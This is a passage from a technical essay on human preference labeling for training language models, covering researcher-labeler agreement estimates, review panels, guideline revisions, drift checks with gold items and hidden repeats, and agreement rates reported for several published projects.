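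$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.84$$

A labeler who is right with probability p agrees with a researcher in the same two ways:

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.77 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.90$$

The labeler and the researcher disagree on 23 of every 100 comparisons. The labeler is right on about 14.5 of those and the researcher on about 8.5, so the researcher is wrong in 63% of disagreements.

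This may be because labelers, who did the task all day, applied the researchers' common standard more consistently than any one researcher, who did it only occasionally. The "correct" answer here means the one researchers would tend to converge on, which might still differ from developer intent.

The 63% figure is sensitive to error in the two agreement rates, which have standard errors of 4 points for researchers and 2 for labelers. If the true rates were 77% for researchers and 75% for labelers, the researcher would be wrong in 45% of disagreements. If they were 69% and 79%, the researcher would be wrong in 89%. The gap between the two rates is smaller than their combined standard error of about 4.5 points, so the data aren't enough to show that labelers were more accurate.

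It is safer to conclude only that researchers are wrong in some of their disagreements with labelers. If labelers and researchers were equally accurate, each would be wrong in half of their disagreements. With researcher accuracy q at 0.84, a researcher would be wrong in 16% of disagreements even if the labeler chose at random.

Suppose that researchers and labelers all make the same mistake on 10% of pairs. The observed agreement rates then imply that researchers are right about 73% of the time and labelers 80%, rather than 84% and 90%. The proportion of disagreements in which the researcher is wrong hardly changes, at 64%, because mistakes that everyone makes never appear as disagreements, so feedback on disagreements cannot reveal them. But if researchers share a mistake that labelers don't make, the researcher is wrong in a larger proportion of disagreements.

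The most doubtful assumption is that there is a single correct answer, because many disagreements seem to be about length, format and taste, where nobody is wrong. The calculation applies best to slips and misread rules, which are also the cases that feedback can properly correct.

### Panels of researchers

A researcher who treats their own choice as the right answer may therefore be teaching labelers a mistake in about half of their corrections. Asking more researchers reduces this risk. Under the same assumptions, one researcher is right 84% of the time, a majority of three 93%, and a majority of five 97%. When a labeler disagrees with the majority, the majority is wrong in 40% of cases with three researchers and 23% with five.

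The panel's vote count is more useful than its majority choice. If all three researchers disagree with the labeler, they are wrong about 6% of the time. If they split two to one against the labeler, the majority is wrong 63% of the time, as often as a single researcher who disagrees, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. So researchers should send a correction only when the panel is unanimous. A split suggests a gap in the rules or a difference of taste, and the labeler's choice should stand while the researchers find out which.

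The panel needs only 46 extra judgments instead of 200, because one researcher judges all 100 comparisons and two colleagues judge only the 23 on which that researcher and the labeler differ. About 6 of the 23 end in a correction, and on average fewer than one of those corrections is wrong. A researcher working alone would have corrected all 23 and been wrong in 14 or 15 of them. However, the panel catches only about 6 of the labeler's 10 mistakes, while the lone researcher would have caught 8 or 9.

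Panel members, like labelers on shared items, have to choose before they talk. The two colleagues should not know what the first researcher chose, and ideally should judge the disputed pairs mixed in with ordinary ones, so they can't tell which are disputed. The panel can then compare reasons without names, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues arranged, with the labeler's reason among them. This lets a researcher who missed a wrong date notice it without having to concede to a labeler.

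A unanimous panel can be wrong if its members share a taste. If three researchers who sit together all dislike length, they will correct every labeler who prefers long answers, with no disagreement among themselves to warn them. At least one member should come from outside the group that trains the labelers, such as someone who helped write the developer's policy on how its models should behave.

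## Changing the guidelines while labels are still coming in

When researchers on a panel disagree about which of two answers is better, they have no rule to teach the labeler and have to write one. Labels keep arriving while they write it, so earlier labels may follow a rule that the researchers have since replaced.

### What changed during InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions when the wording proved confusing or inconsistent, and they also changed the questions labelers answered about each output. They dropped a question about potential harm because it was too speculative. It was especially hard to answer because many prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers tried out the models. The researchers asked instead whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer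 assistant. Labelers can mostly answer these questions from the text alone, but the questions cover fewer kinds of harm. For example, a convincing fake product review could get a "no" on every question, although many people would call it potentially harmful.

Because the questions changed, not every prompt has an answer to every question. Labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as "ambiguous" and 7.9% of the test prompts as "intent unclear". The paper reports each label for only one of the two sets. The labels may be two names for the same question, but anyone reusing the data would have to guess.

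The researchers deliberately put helpfulness first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They call the evaluation standard "what we really care about", but didn't train on it because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request. The right amount of caution depends on the application, and a model trained to refuse might also refuse innocuous requests.

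The reward model therefore learned an order of priorities that the researchers did not ultimately endorse. The damage seems to have been limited. On tasks where the output should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The more helpful answer is usually also the more truthful one, so the order matters only when the two conflict. But Ouyang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on labels that put truthfulness first, so it is unknown how much harm this choice did.

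### Why researchers' criteria change

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi et al., 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category as they label examples. Nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, on average, so each expert changed the label on an average of roughly 37 pages.

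For six of the nine, the changes were significantly lopsided. Someone who was merely careless would move about as many pages into a category as out of it, so these six had probably changed their criteria. This is better evidence of a changing standard than the study of twice-rated research ideas, where most of the inconsistency had no clear direction.

*Who Validates the Validators?*, the study of nine programmers grading a model's outputs, shows in more detail how such changes happen. The model had to list well-known people and things mentioned in tweets, without listing hashtags. One participant noticed that some outputs included "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to decide whether this was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," they said. Two other participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted Nike left out and the other wanted it listed without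 the symbol. Neither reading is wrong, and no one would have noticed the difference if the model had never produced such an output.

People also resist changing their criteria. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. A researcher who has already corrected forty labelers on a criterion has even more reason to keep it.

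Changing the criteria doesn't always improve them. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realized it was too strict, or just got used to the model's mistakes. Before researchers relax a rule, they should check that their reason is based on what users need and would still hold if the model had followed the old rule perfectly.

### From a hard case to a new rule

In the running example, labelers disagree about whether dating *The Starry Night* a year too early is a slight error. To find out whether this is a one-off, researchers first collect similar cases from the channel, split panels and low-agreement items in the shared pool. Suppose they find thirty pairs in which one answer has a wrong date, name or number. The instructions don't define a slight error, so a rule is missing.

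In other cases two rules conflict. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe how their team at Cisco reconciled its definitions of harassment, one of its categories of harmful content. The team had a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt for software, and these contradicted each other on points such as whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team settled each contradiction and merged the three into one document.

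For the painting, the researchers might draft this rule: "If the user asked for a date, name or number, getting it wrong is more than a slight error." They then apply it to old items, including ones everyone already agreed on. Suppose that in one of those items, one answer gives a slightly wrong date and the other only describes the painter's childhood. Everyone preferred the first answer, but a labeler who followed the new rule mechanically would pick the second. The draft needs an exception for answers that don't address the question.

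Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) automated much of this process in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*. They had language models mark terms such as disease names in biomedical abstracts and compared the results with reference answers. In each round, a model reviewed the most common type of error alongside cases it had handled correctly, then wrote one new rule with a condition, an instruction and an exception. The researchers prompted the model to add this rule to the guideline without changing the outcome of known-correct cases. If the new version brought no gain, they discarded it and stopped. They refined the guidelines on 10 documents and measured the effect on 100 others. The refined guidelines showed promise, but the researchers still see substantial room for improvement.

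Testing on fresh documents matters because a rule written to fix thirty cases will nearly always fix those thirty, but it may still fail on others. Adding one rule at a time lets researchers see which rule caused a change.

Berlin and Swanda look for unclear rules by having models from different vendors label the same conversations. When the models disagree, software traces the disagreement to a section of the document and proposes an edit. A person accepts or changes the edit, and the models relabel the conversations to show whether the edit solved the problem without causing new ones. Preference researchers could use this as a cheap first test of a draft before any labeler sees it.

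However, a rule that models apply consistently may still confuse people. When three models judged whether test conversations showed an intent to commit a non-violent crime, they were not unanimous on 8% of them. Three people reading the same definition document were not unanimous on 30%. Berlin and Swanda argue that such detailed definitions exceed what people can hold in working memory, so annotators fall back on intuition. This can't be the whole explanation, because the harassment document is more than 300 lines long, yet people using it did almost as well as the models (4.3% not unanimous, against 3.8%). Non-violent crime is a much broader category, ranging from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. Still, every added rule is one more thing to remember, so researchers should also look for rules to delete.

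Researchers can limit the disruption from a new rule by choosing when to announce it. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of clinical trial results, annotators revised their guideline over three batches totaling 132 abstracts to produce version 1, then labeled eight more abstracts to make sure everyone understood it. They labeled the remaining 360 under version 1 and saved three further updates for version 2. Preference researchers can't freeze their rules for a whole project, because new models bring new kinds of output, but they can hold changes until the end of a batch.

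Finally, the labeling tool should store with every label the latest guideline version that the labeler had opened and passed a short test on. The announcement date is a poor substitute because some labelers will read the new rule days later, especially on a project like OpenAI's Project Lily, where hundreds of contractors work from written guides.

Some data teams keep much poorer records. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) is an interview study of data for systems that interpret their surroundings. One expert said that clients often provide guidelines, "but we frequently revise them to improve efficiency." Another problem in the study was weak logging, which prevents teams from tracing how people decided on a label.

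*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. If researchers later change a guideline, such as the one about wrong dates, they can find the labels that relied on it without rereading every item.

### What mixed versions do to a reward model

Suppose that an old rule favored lively answers over accurate ones when the stakes were low, and a new rule reverses this. The training data has 1,000 comparisons between a lively answer with an error and a duller, accurate one. Labelers made 600 of them under the old rule and 400 under the new one, and everyone followed the rule they had. The reward model sees only that people chose the lively answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is then

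$$r(\text{lively}) - r(\text{accurate}) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

This is a weak form of the old rule. If 90% of choices had favored the lively answer, the gap would be 2.2.

A weak preference in the reward model can still become a strong one in the trained policy. With the penalty β described earlier, training the policy all the way to its optimum multiplies the odds of the lively answer by e^(0.41/β). If β is 0.1 and the starting model wrote both kinds of answer equally often, the trained model would write the lively, inaccurate kind about 98% of the time. This overstates the likely effect, because real training usually stops short of the optimum and answers differ in many other ways. Still, the researchers can't assume that a small reward gap favoring their abandoned rule is harmless.

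New labels won't fix the problem quickly either. The team needs 600 labels under the new rule to cancel the old ones, and 5,400 before 90% of the choices favor accuracy.

Mixing guideline versions also distorts measured agreement. If a shared pool had the same mix of old and new labels, two labels for the same item would match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A researcher who didn't know about the two versions could easily conclude that lively writing is a matter of taste.

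Changing the guideline can also distort comparisons between models. If one model beats a baseline 60% of the time under the old guideline and its successor beats the same baseline 68% of the time under the new one, some of the gain may come from the new guideline. In their study of research ideas, Zhang and colleagues handled this by having participants rate some ideas in both rounds, then subtracting each person's change on the repeated ideas from that person's second-round ratings. Preference researchers can likewise have labelers judge some of the first model's outputs again. If its win rate rises to 66% under the new guideline, only about two points of the eight-point gain are due to the better model.

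### What to do with the old labels

Researchers can relabel the old items, discard them, give them less weight in training, or tag them with their guideline version so that the reward model can treat them differently. For the 1,000 comparisons above, the options work out as follows:

| Treatment of the 600 old labels | New judgments needed | Weight on the new rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
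| Leave them in | 0 | 40% | The model learns the old rule |
| Relabel | 600 | 100% | Labelers' time |
| Discard | 0 | 100% | Only 400 comparisons remain |
| Count each as a quarter | 0 | 73% | Some of the old rule survives |
| Tag with the version | 0 | Up to 100% | The model must learn to use the tag |

At three minutes per comparison, relabeling would take 30 hours. This is usually worth it when researchers have reversed a rule and can find the affected labels. They should keep the old labels on file but hide them from labelers, who may otherwise repeat their earlier choices to be consistent.

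*PrionNER*, a dataset of medical terms in abstracts about prion diseases, shows how well relabeling can work and what can get lost. Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *PrionNER*, had two annotators label 247 training abstracts separately while the guidelines were still changing. Both annotators then labeled another 70 abstracts, resolved their disagreements, and carried the resulting decisions back to the training data. The paper lists seven rules that changed along the way:

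| Early practice | Final rule |
|---|---|
| Leave "brain" unlabeled | Label it as an anatomical location |
| Leave "died" and "death" unlabeled | Label them as complications |
| Leave "Heidenhain variant" unlabeled | Label it as sporadic Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease |
| Label scan settings such as FLAIR as imaging tests | Label them as imaging sequences |
| Use the autopsy label only for explicit mentions of the procedure | Include words such as "pathologically" |
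| Label whole phrases such as "sensitivity of 61%" | Label only the number |
| Separate dates from durations inconsistently | Always label them separately |

Many of these changes are easy to apply to old data, since a text search will find every use of "brain". Applying a preference rule about slight errors takes more work, because someone has to read both answers again. Dao and colleagues did not keep each annotator's original labels as separate versions, so they could not formally compare how the two annotators had labeled the training data.

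Discarding old labels is the simplest option when labels are plentiful, as long as researchers discard only the ones the change affects. For example, if the change reverses a rule that put liveliness ahead of accuracy, an old label is still correct when the accurate answer is also the livelier one. Removing unreliable labels made the reward model worse in the earlier summarization project, but those labels were only noisy. Labels that follow a reversed rule are wrong in a consistent direction, so their errors don't average out as more labels are added.

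Giving old labels less weight makes sense when researchers can't tell which ones a change affects, or when the new rule only refines the old one. It works poorly when the new rule reverses the old one. In the example, the reward model starts to favor accuracy only when each old label counts for less than two-thirds of a new one.

Tagging each label with its guideline version keeps all the data. During training, the reward model receives the version with each prompt and output. When the model scores the policy's outputs, researchers set the version to the current one. The model can then still learn from the old labels about clarity or relevance, which the change didn't affect. With only a few labels under the new version, though, the model may not learn how it differs from the old one. Tagging best suits cases like InstructGPT, where researchers knowingly used different priorities for training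 and evaluation and might want both sets of labels later.

Researchers can also make future changes easier by asking labelers to group items as they label. Kulesza and colleagues let people create groups within a category, such as "cat poster" within "not a cat", and move a whole group if they changed their minds. People revised more labels this way and labeled more consistently. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) uses labelers' disagreements to identify ambiguous concepts and postpones deciding where the boundary lies until after labeling, though this costs more at the labeling stage. In preference work, labelers could tag each choice with its main reason, such as "wrong date". Researchers who changed the rule about dates could then use the tag to find the affected choices.

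### When the change concerns who should judge

Some revisions keep the rating standard but change who applies it. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on new instructions for contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the old and new wording. Contractors could previously skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. Under the new rule, they could not skip prompts that required specialized knowledge and instead had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

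One contractor objected that they thought skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only the parts they understand.

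Google's defense is reasonable as long as it keeps those partial judgments separate. Someone with no medical training can tell that an answer about drug doses is badly formatted. But if they give each answer a single overall rating, they may score a well-written answer with a dangerous dose above a clumsy, correct one. The average would then shift in favor of good writing, although nobody had decided that accuracy should matter less. Google could prevent this by using the contractors' notes to leave non-specialists' ratings out of its measures of accuracy.

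## Repeated checks and what they can detect

Labelers can gradually change how they apply instructions, even when the instructions stay the same for months. Researchers look for this drift by repeatedly comparing new labels with a reference, and their choice of reference limits what they can detect.

### Four checks

A gold item is a comparison that researchers mix into a labeler's ordinary work after fixing its answer in advance. The shared pool lets researchers compare a labeler's choices with those of other labelers. A hidden repeat is an item that a labeler has already judged, presented later as if it were new. Researchers can also label a fresh sample of ordinary items themselves before they look at the labelers' choices.

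| Check | Compares a label with | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | An answer fixed in advance | Careless work, misread rules, drift by one labeler or the whole team | Mistakes on kinds of output that the gold items don't include |
| Shared pool | Other labelers' choices | A labeler who is out of line with the team | Mistakes and drift that the team shares |
| Hidden repeats | The same labeler's earlier choice | Inconsistency, and change since the first judgment | A rule that the labeler misread the same way both times |
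| Fresh researcher labels | A researcher's choice now | Differences between labelers and researchers on current outputs | Mistakes and drift that researchers and labelers share |

The shared pool can miss consensual drift, in which people who work together change in the same direction. This is a serious weakness in teams that talk to each other. Suppose that in January 90% of labelers prefer an accurate answer to a lively one with a wrong date. After months of discussion they become more forgiving, and by June 90% prefer the lively one. Two labelers agree on such pairs 82% of the time in both months (0.9² + 0.1²), so the shared pool doesn't reveal the change. But their agreement with a gold answer from January falls from 90% to 10%.

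If a whole team of labelers becomes more forgiving between January and June, only a fixed standard outside the team's current habits can reveal the change. Gold answers are one such standard. The labelers' own choices from January are another, because most of the team would reverse them if shown the same comparisons in June, though the reversals wouldn't show which choice was right. New labels from researchers work only if the researchers haven't changed too. A researcher who has spent six months in the same chat channel as the labelers may have become just as forgiving, so researchers also need hidden repeats.

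Hidden repeats can't reveal a stable misunderstanding. As Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can look perfectly reliable. But repeats do help researchers interpret the other checks. Suppose a labeler gives the same answer to 80% of repeated two-way comparisons, doesn't remember the earlier ones, and picks their own usual answer with probability q each time. Then

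$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.80 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.89$$

Even a perfectly consistent researcher with the same standard would match this labeler at most 89% of the time. If the actual agreement rate is 65%, inconsistency can't explain the whole gap, and the two are probably applying different standards.

### How many items a check needs

Suppose a researcher checks 50 of a labeler's items and finds 77% agreement, the rate on the summarization project. The 95% interval is

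$$0.77 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{50}} \approx 0.77 \pm 0.12$$

The labeler's true rate could plausibly be from 65% to 89%. This range is wider than the gap between researchers' own agreement rates on the hardest and easiest comparisons in that project.

Detecting a change takes more items, because both the earlier and the later rate are uncertain. For an 80% chance of finding a real fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items needed in each period is roughly

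$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Fall in agreement | Items needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 77% to 72% | about 1,190 |
| 77% to 67% | about 310 |
| 77% to 57% | about 80 |
| 77% to 50% | about 50 |

The last row describes a labeler who has started choosing at random. A check of 50 items will usually detect this, but it will usually miss a labeler whose standard has shifted by 10 points.

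Weekly checks of single labelers are even weaker. The labeler in the earlier example did 400 comparisons a month, including 40 to 80 from the shared pool, or at most about 20 a week. With 20 items in each of two weeks, researchers would detect a real 10-point fall only about 11% of the time. At that pace, collecting 310 items would take nearly four months for each of the two periods, while the typical data contract that Lambert describes lasts about six weeks.

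Testing every labeler every week also produces false alarms. In a team of 40, about one person a week will show a statistically significant drop in score by chance alone. That person will probably score better the next week even without a correction, so researchers who give one may wrongly conclude that it worked.

Researchers could check more items, but at three minutes each, 310 items would take one labeler more than 15 hours in one period. Pooling results across labelers takes less of each person's time. Eight items a week from each of 40 labelers add up to 320, which is roughly enough to detect a 10-point drop across the whole team from one week to the next. The true requirement is somewhat higher because judgments by the same person aren't independent. Pooling suits consensual drift, which by definition affects many labelers at once. It won't reveal a problem with one labeler, because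 a 10-point drop in one person's results lowers the team's average by only a quarter of a point.

Using the same items in both checks also reduces the number of judgments researchers have to make. Suppose a labeler reverses 20% of their earlier choices, moving away from the researchers' answer on 15% of items and toward it on 5%. The labeler's agreement with the researchers falls by 10 points, and about 155 repeated items are enough to detect the drop. Researchers need to label those items only once, so they make 155 judgments instead of the 620 that two fresh samples would require.

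Repeating items also keeps their difficulty constant. With fresh samples, agreement can fall simply because a newer model's outputs are more alike and harder to choose between.

### Announced and unannounced checks

These calculations assume that people judge check items the way they judge other items. Psychologists had reason to doubt this by the early 1970s, when they were training observers to record behavior with a written code and using the records as data.

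For *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) hired 18 students to code videotapes of mothers and their children. The students trained until they averaged at least 70% agreement with a reference coding for two days in a row. They then coded new segments, which they believed were real data. The researchers told one group that nobody would check this work, a second that someone would later check a random 20% of it, and a third that someone would check it on certain days, which the researchers then announced. In fact, the researchers compared everyone's work with the reference coding every day.

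Average agreement fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% on the first day of data collection. The three groups did not differ significantly overall, but the students who expected announced checks did better on the two check days than on the days around them. The other groups showed no significant rise on those days, so easier tape probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Feeling unobserved may not explain the whole fall, because the daily feedback also stopped when training ended. Agreement was also lower on more complex segments (r = −0.52), and the later segments may have been harder, since the students watched them in the order of filming. But an earlier experiment by Reid, with a different tape and a more complicated code, found a larger fall, of 25 percentage points.

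The experiment doesn't support the idea that labelers are more careful when any item might be a check. Students who expected random checks did no better than those who expected none, though groups of six are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The better reason for unannounced checks is that they measure ordinary work. An announced check measures how well labelers can do when they try, which helps distinguish a lapse of effort from a misunderstanding. Taplin and Reid suggest training observers well past the required level, so that their work is still acceptable after it declines.

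Kent and colleagues (1977), in *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment*, separated three ways in which a check can overstate reliability. Three groups of four observers coded disruptive behavior in classroom videotapes for 22 days. Measured reliability was considerably higher when observers knew when the check would happen and who would do it, when no one was present to prevent cheating, and when the researchers compared observers within a group instead of across groups. (In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, a related experiment, observers even matched the version of the code that their named checker used.)

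The comparison across groups is the most useful for preference labeling. All the groups used the same nine-category code, so higher agreement within groups than between them suggests that each group had developed its own reading of the code. Researchers can look for the same pattern by giving shared items to labelers who have different reviewers and don't read each other's threads. If agreement is 80% within each group but 68% between them, the groups have probably drifted apart. Researchers still need a fixed standard to detect drift in the same direction across all the groups.

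Unannounced checks don't require deception. When labelers start, researchers can tell them that some items are checks without saying which. Check items should have the same pay and time limit as other items and appear on ordinary days.

### Drift in recent labeling projects

The observer experiments are about fifty years old and concern a different task. Four studies from 2026 examined changes or inconsistency in people's labels, and their results are less clear-cut.

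In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Kappa for the whole dataset was a respectable 0.76, so a team that reported only that figure would have missed the decline.

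Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three people labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly, and they recommend shorter time windows or live group sessions.

Another possible explanation is that the annotators discussed their labels. A kappa of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task with a blurry line between negative and neutral. The labeling tool hid the annotators' choices from one another, but all three stayed within a minute of each other for 901 tweets, so they may well have been in the same room and talking. If so, the early figures were inflated, and agreement later fell partly because they began to work separately. The study can't determine whether this happened,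 so preference researchers who followed its advice might raise agreement without improving the labels.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend having annotators relabel a small fixed set of training items at the start of each batch. This is a sensible way to detect consensual drift, but they did not test it. Another of their measures, the length of runs of identical labels, needs no extra items. These runs grew longer for two of the three annotators as the project went on, which suggests that the two were paying less attention. In two-way comparisons where the tool randomizes which side each output appears on, runs of left or right choices should average two. Much longer runs suggest that the labeler has stopped reading.

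*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats to check how consistently people label a matter of taste. Two researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology and marked the ones that annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 early items came back later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%), and the other to 67 (84%).

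The second annotator was more consistent than the first, but marked 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. The hidden repeats could not have measured this jump, because both showings of an item fell in the same batch. This is modest evidence of drift, since it comes from one person and the trend over the whole task was not quite significant (p = 0.07). But the jump resembles the abrupt fall that Taplin and Reid found at the end of training. Researchers should repeat some items across batches, and do the most checking just after a break, a new guideline or the end of training.

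Sudden lapses within a session seem to be rare. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each labeled 200 small images of things like cats and trucks. Only 18 workers, or 0.7%, became more than 10 percentage points less accurate between the first and second halves of their session. Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. One of these nine passed nine of ten checks, although their accuracy fell to about 15% for a short stretch in the middle before recovering. If that stretch lasted 20 images, it would lower accuracy for the whole session by only about 8 points, so researchers should plot accuracy over the course of the session as well as average it. These images have right answers and the sessions were short, so the study is weak evidence about how taste changes over months.

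In the last of the four, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of these (20%) the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A 15-point change need not reverse a choice between two answers, and a greeting gives people little to like or dislike. These differences should not be called drift, because the ratings may vary without moving in any direction. To measure drift, researchers should repeat items on which the labeler first reported a clear preference, though those items will overstate the labeler's general consistency.

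### Why gold items wear out

Gold items seem to solve most of these problems only while their answers stay fixed and labelers don't know which items they are. In preference work, the right answers eventually change and labelers learn to recognize the items.

On the 2019 OpenAI project, Scale AI took its gold items from the starting model's outputs and varied their frequency according to its confidence in each labeler. Ziegler and colleagues note that gold items were indistinguishable from real ones at first, but not later in training. For example, as the model learned to copy whole sentences, a set of four summaries in the old style would have stood out.

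A labeler who can spot the gold items is like Taplin and Reid's students on an announced check day. Suppose a labeler is right 81% of the time when they suspect a check and 65% otherwise. If they recognize half of the gold items, they will score 73% on gold items, 8 points above their accuracy on the labels used to train the model. Ziegler and colleagues don't say whether any labeler took advantage of this.

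Old gold items can also miss new kinds of mistakes. A labeler could judge every summary from the starting model correctly and still prefer copied ones, and the check would rarely show this because few gold items would include a copied summary. Choosing only items on which trusted labelers agree, as Scale did, also makes the set easier than ordinary work. Some gold answers will become wrong when the guidelines change, and labelers may remember items they have seen several times or discussed in the channel.

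A gold set can be too predictable from the start. When labelers on the 2019 project were still giving scores, Ziegler and colleagues found that if most scores were 7 or 8, bad workers could use simple strategies to get past the filter meant to catch them. Likewise, when labelers choose between answers and the longer one is correct in 80% of gold items, someone who always picks the longer one will score 80% without reading anything.

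Researchers can keep the gold set current by replacing about a quarter of it with the current model's outputs for each batch. If they replaced the whole set, a change in scores could come from the new items, so they can measure drift only on the items that two batches share. They can also include some older outputs in ordinary work so that the older gold items don't stand out. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar to track the model's progress, having labelers compare two outputs from the starting model with two from the current one.

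Labelers' scores on gold items may also depend on whether their trainer wrote the gold answers. In Taplin and Reid's experiment, a professor and two graduate students each trained six observers, and the professor's observers agreed less with the reference coding than the students' observers did. Taplin and Reid suggest that the professor, who had run the first study of observer drift, conveyed an expectation that reliability would fall. But the two graduate students had written the reference coding, so the professor's observers may have learned a slightly different reading of the code. With only three trainers, the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Labelers whose trainer didn't write the gold answers could lose points for the same reason, so researchers should compare gold scores by trainer before they blame the labelers.

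## How much consistency calibration buys

Calibration takes researchers' time, so it matters how much more consistent it makes labels. Few developers publish the agreement rates that would help measure this. Most of the early evidence comes from three projects. On two of them, OpenAI's summarization project and InstructGPT, researchers worked closely with labelers. On the third, Anthropic's researchers mostly left the judgment to the labelers, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

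### Agreement rates in three projects

| Project | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Labeler and researcher, one subset | 77 ± 2% |
| Summarization | Two researchers, same subset | 73 ± 4% |
| Summarization | Labeler and researcher, all training data (estimate) | 73 ± 3% |
| Summarization | Two labelers, training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Two labelers who produced training data | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
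| InstructGPT | Two held-out labelers | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Anthropic | Crowdworker and researcher | about 63% |

The 77% figure covers only comparisons between two summaries from the same small model. Stiennon and colleagues counted only which summary each person chose, and left out pairs on which either person was indifferent. Across the training data as a whole, they estimate that labelers agreed with a researcher 73% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

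Calibration has to make people agree on comparisons they have not yet discussed, which is harder than agreeing after a discussion. The 95% agreement mentioned earlier was between researchers who had discussed the comparison, so it does not measure calibration.

The InstructGPT figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that close contact makes labelers more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues chose their training labelers with a screening test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. The held-out labelers, who produced none of the training data, came from the same vendors but didn't take the test. They still agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did, by 4.7 percentage points, which is more than twice the combined margin of error.

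This doesn't mean that screening or contact made labelers less consistent. The screening test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, and such people may well disagree more about delicate prompts. The held-out labelers may also have had easier outputs to compare. Both figures measure only whether labelers agree with each other, so the held-out group could have been more consistent while matching what the researchers wanted less closely.

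### Anthropic's lighter approach

Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, and they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. Workers held open-ended conversations with a model, which offered two responses at each turn. In one version of the task they chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

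The researchers selected workers by their writing, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge responses well. About 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They added freelancers from Upwork after similarly light vetting, which brought the regular group to around 30. They never filtered workers by how often their judgments matched anyone else's.

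The researchers invited these workers to a Slack channel, partly to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. When workers mentioned that one type of model responded slowly, the researchers raised the rate for those tasks. They also used the channel every day to give guidance and discuss difficult edge cases, but they did not routinely compare workers' choices with their own or make corrections based on such comparisons.

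When the researchers finally compared their own judgments with crowdworkers' on about 320 items, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time. The researchers call this poor, though they suspect the sample was unrepresentative. The standard error from sampling alone is nearly 3 percentage points.

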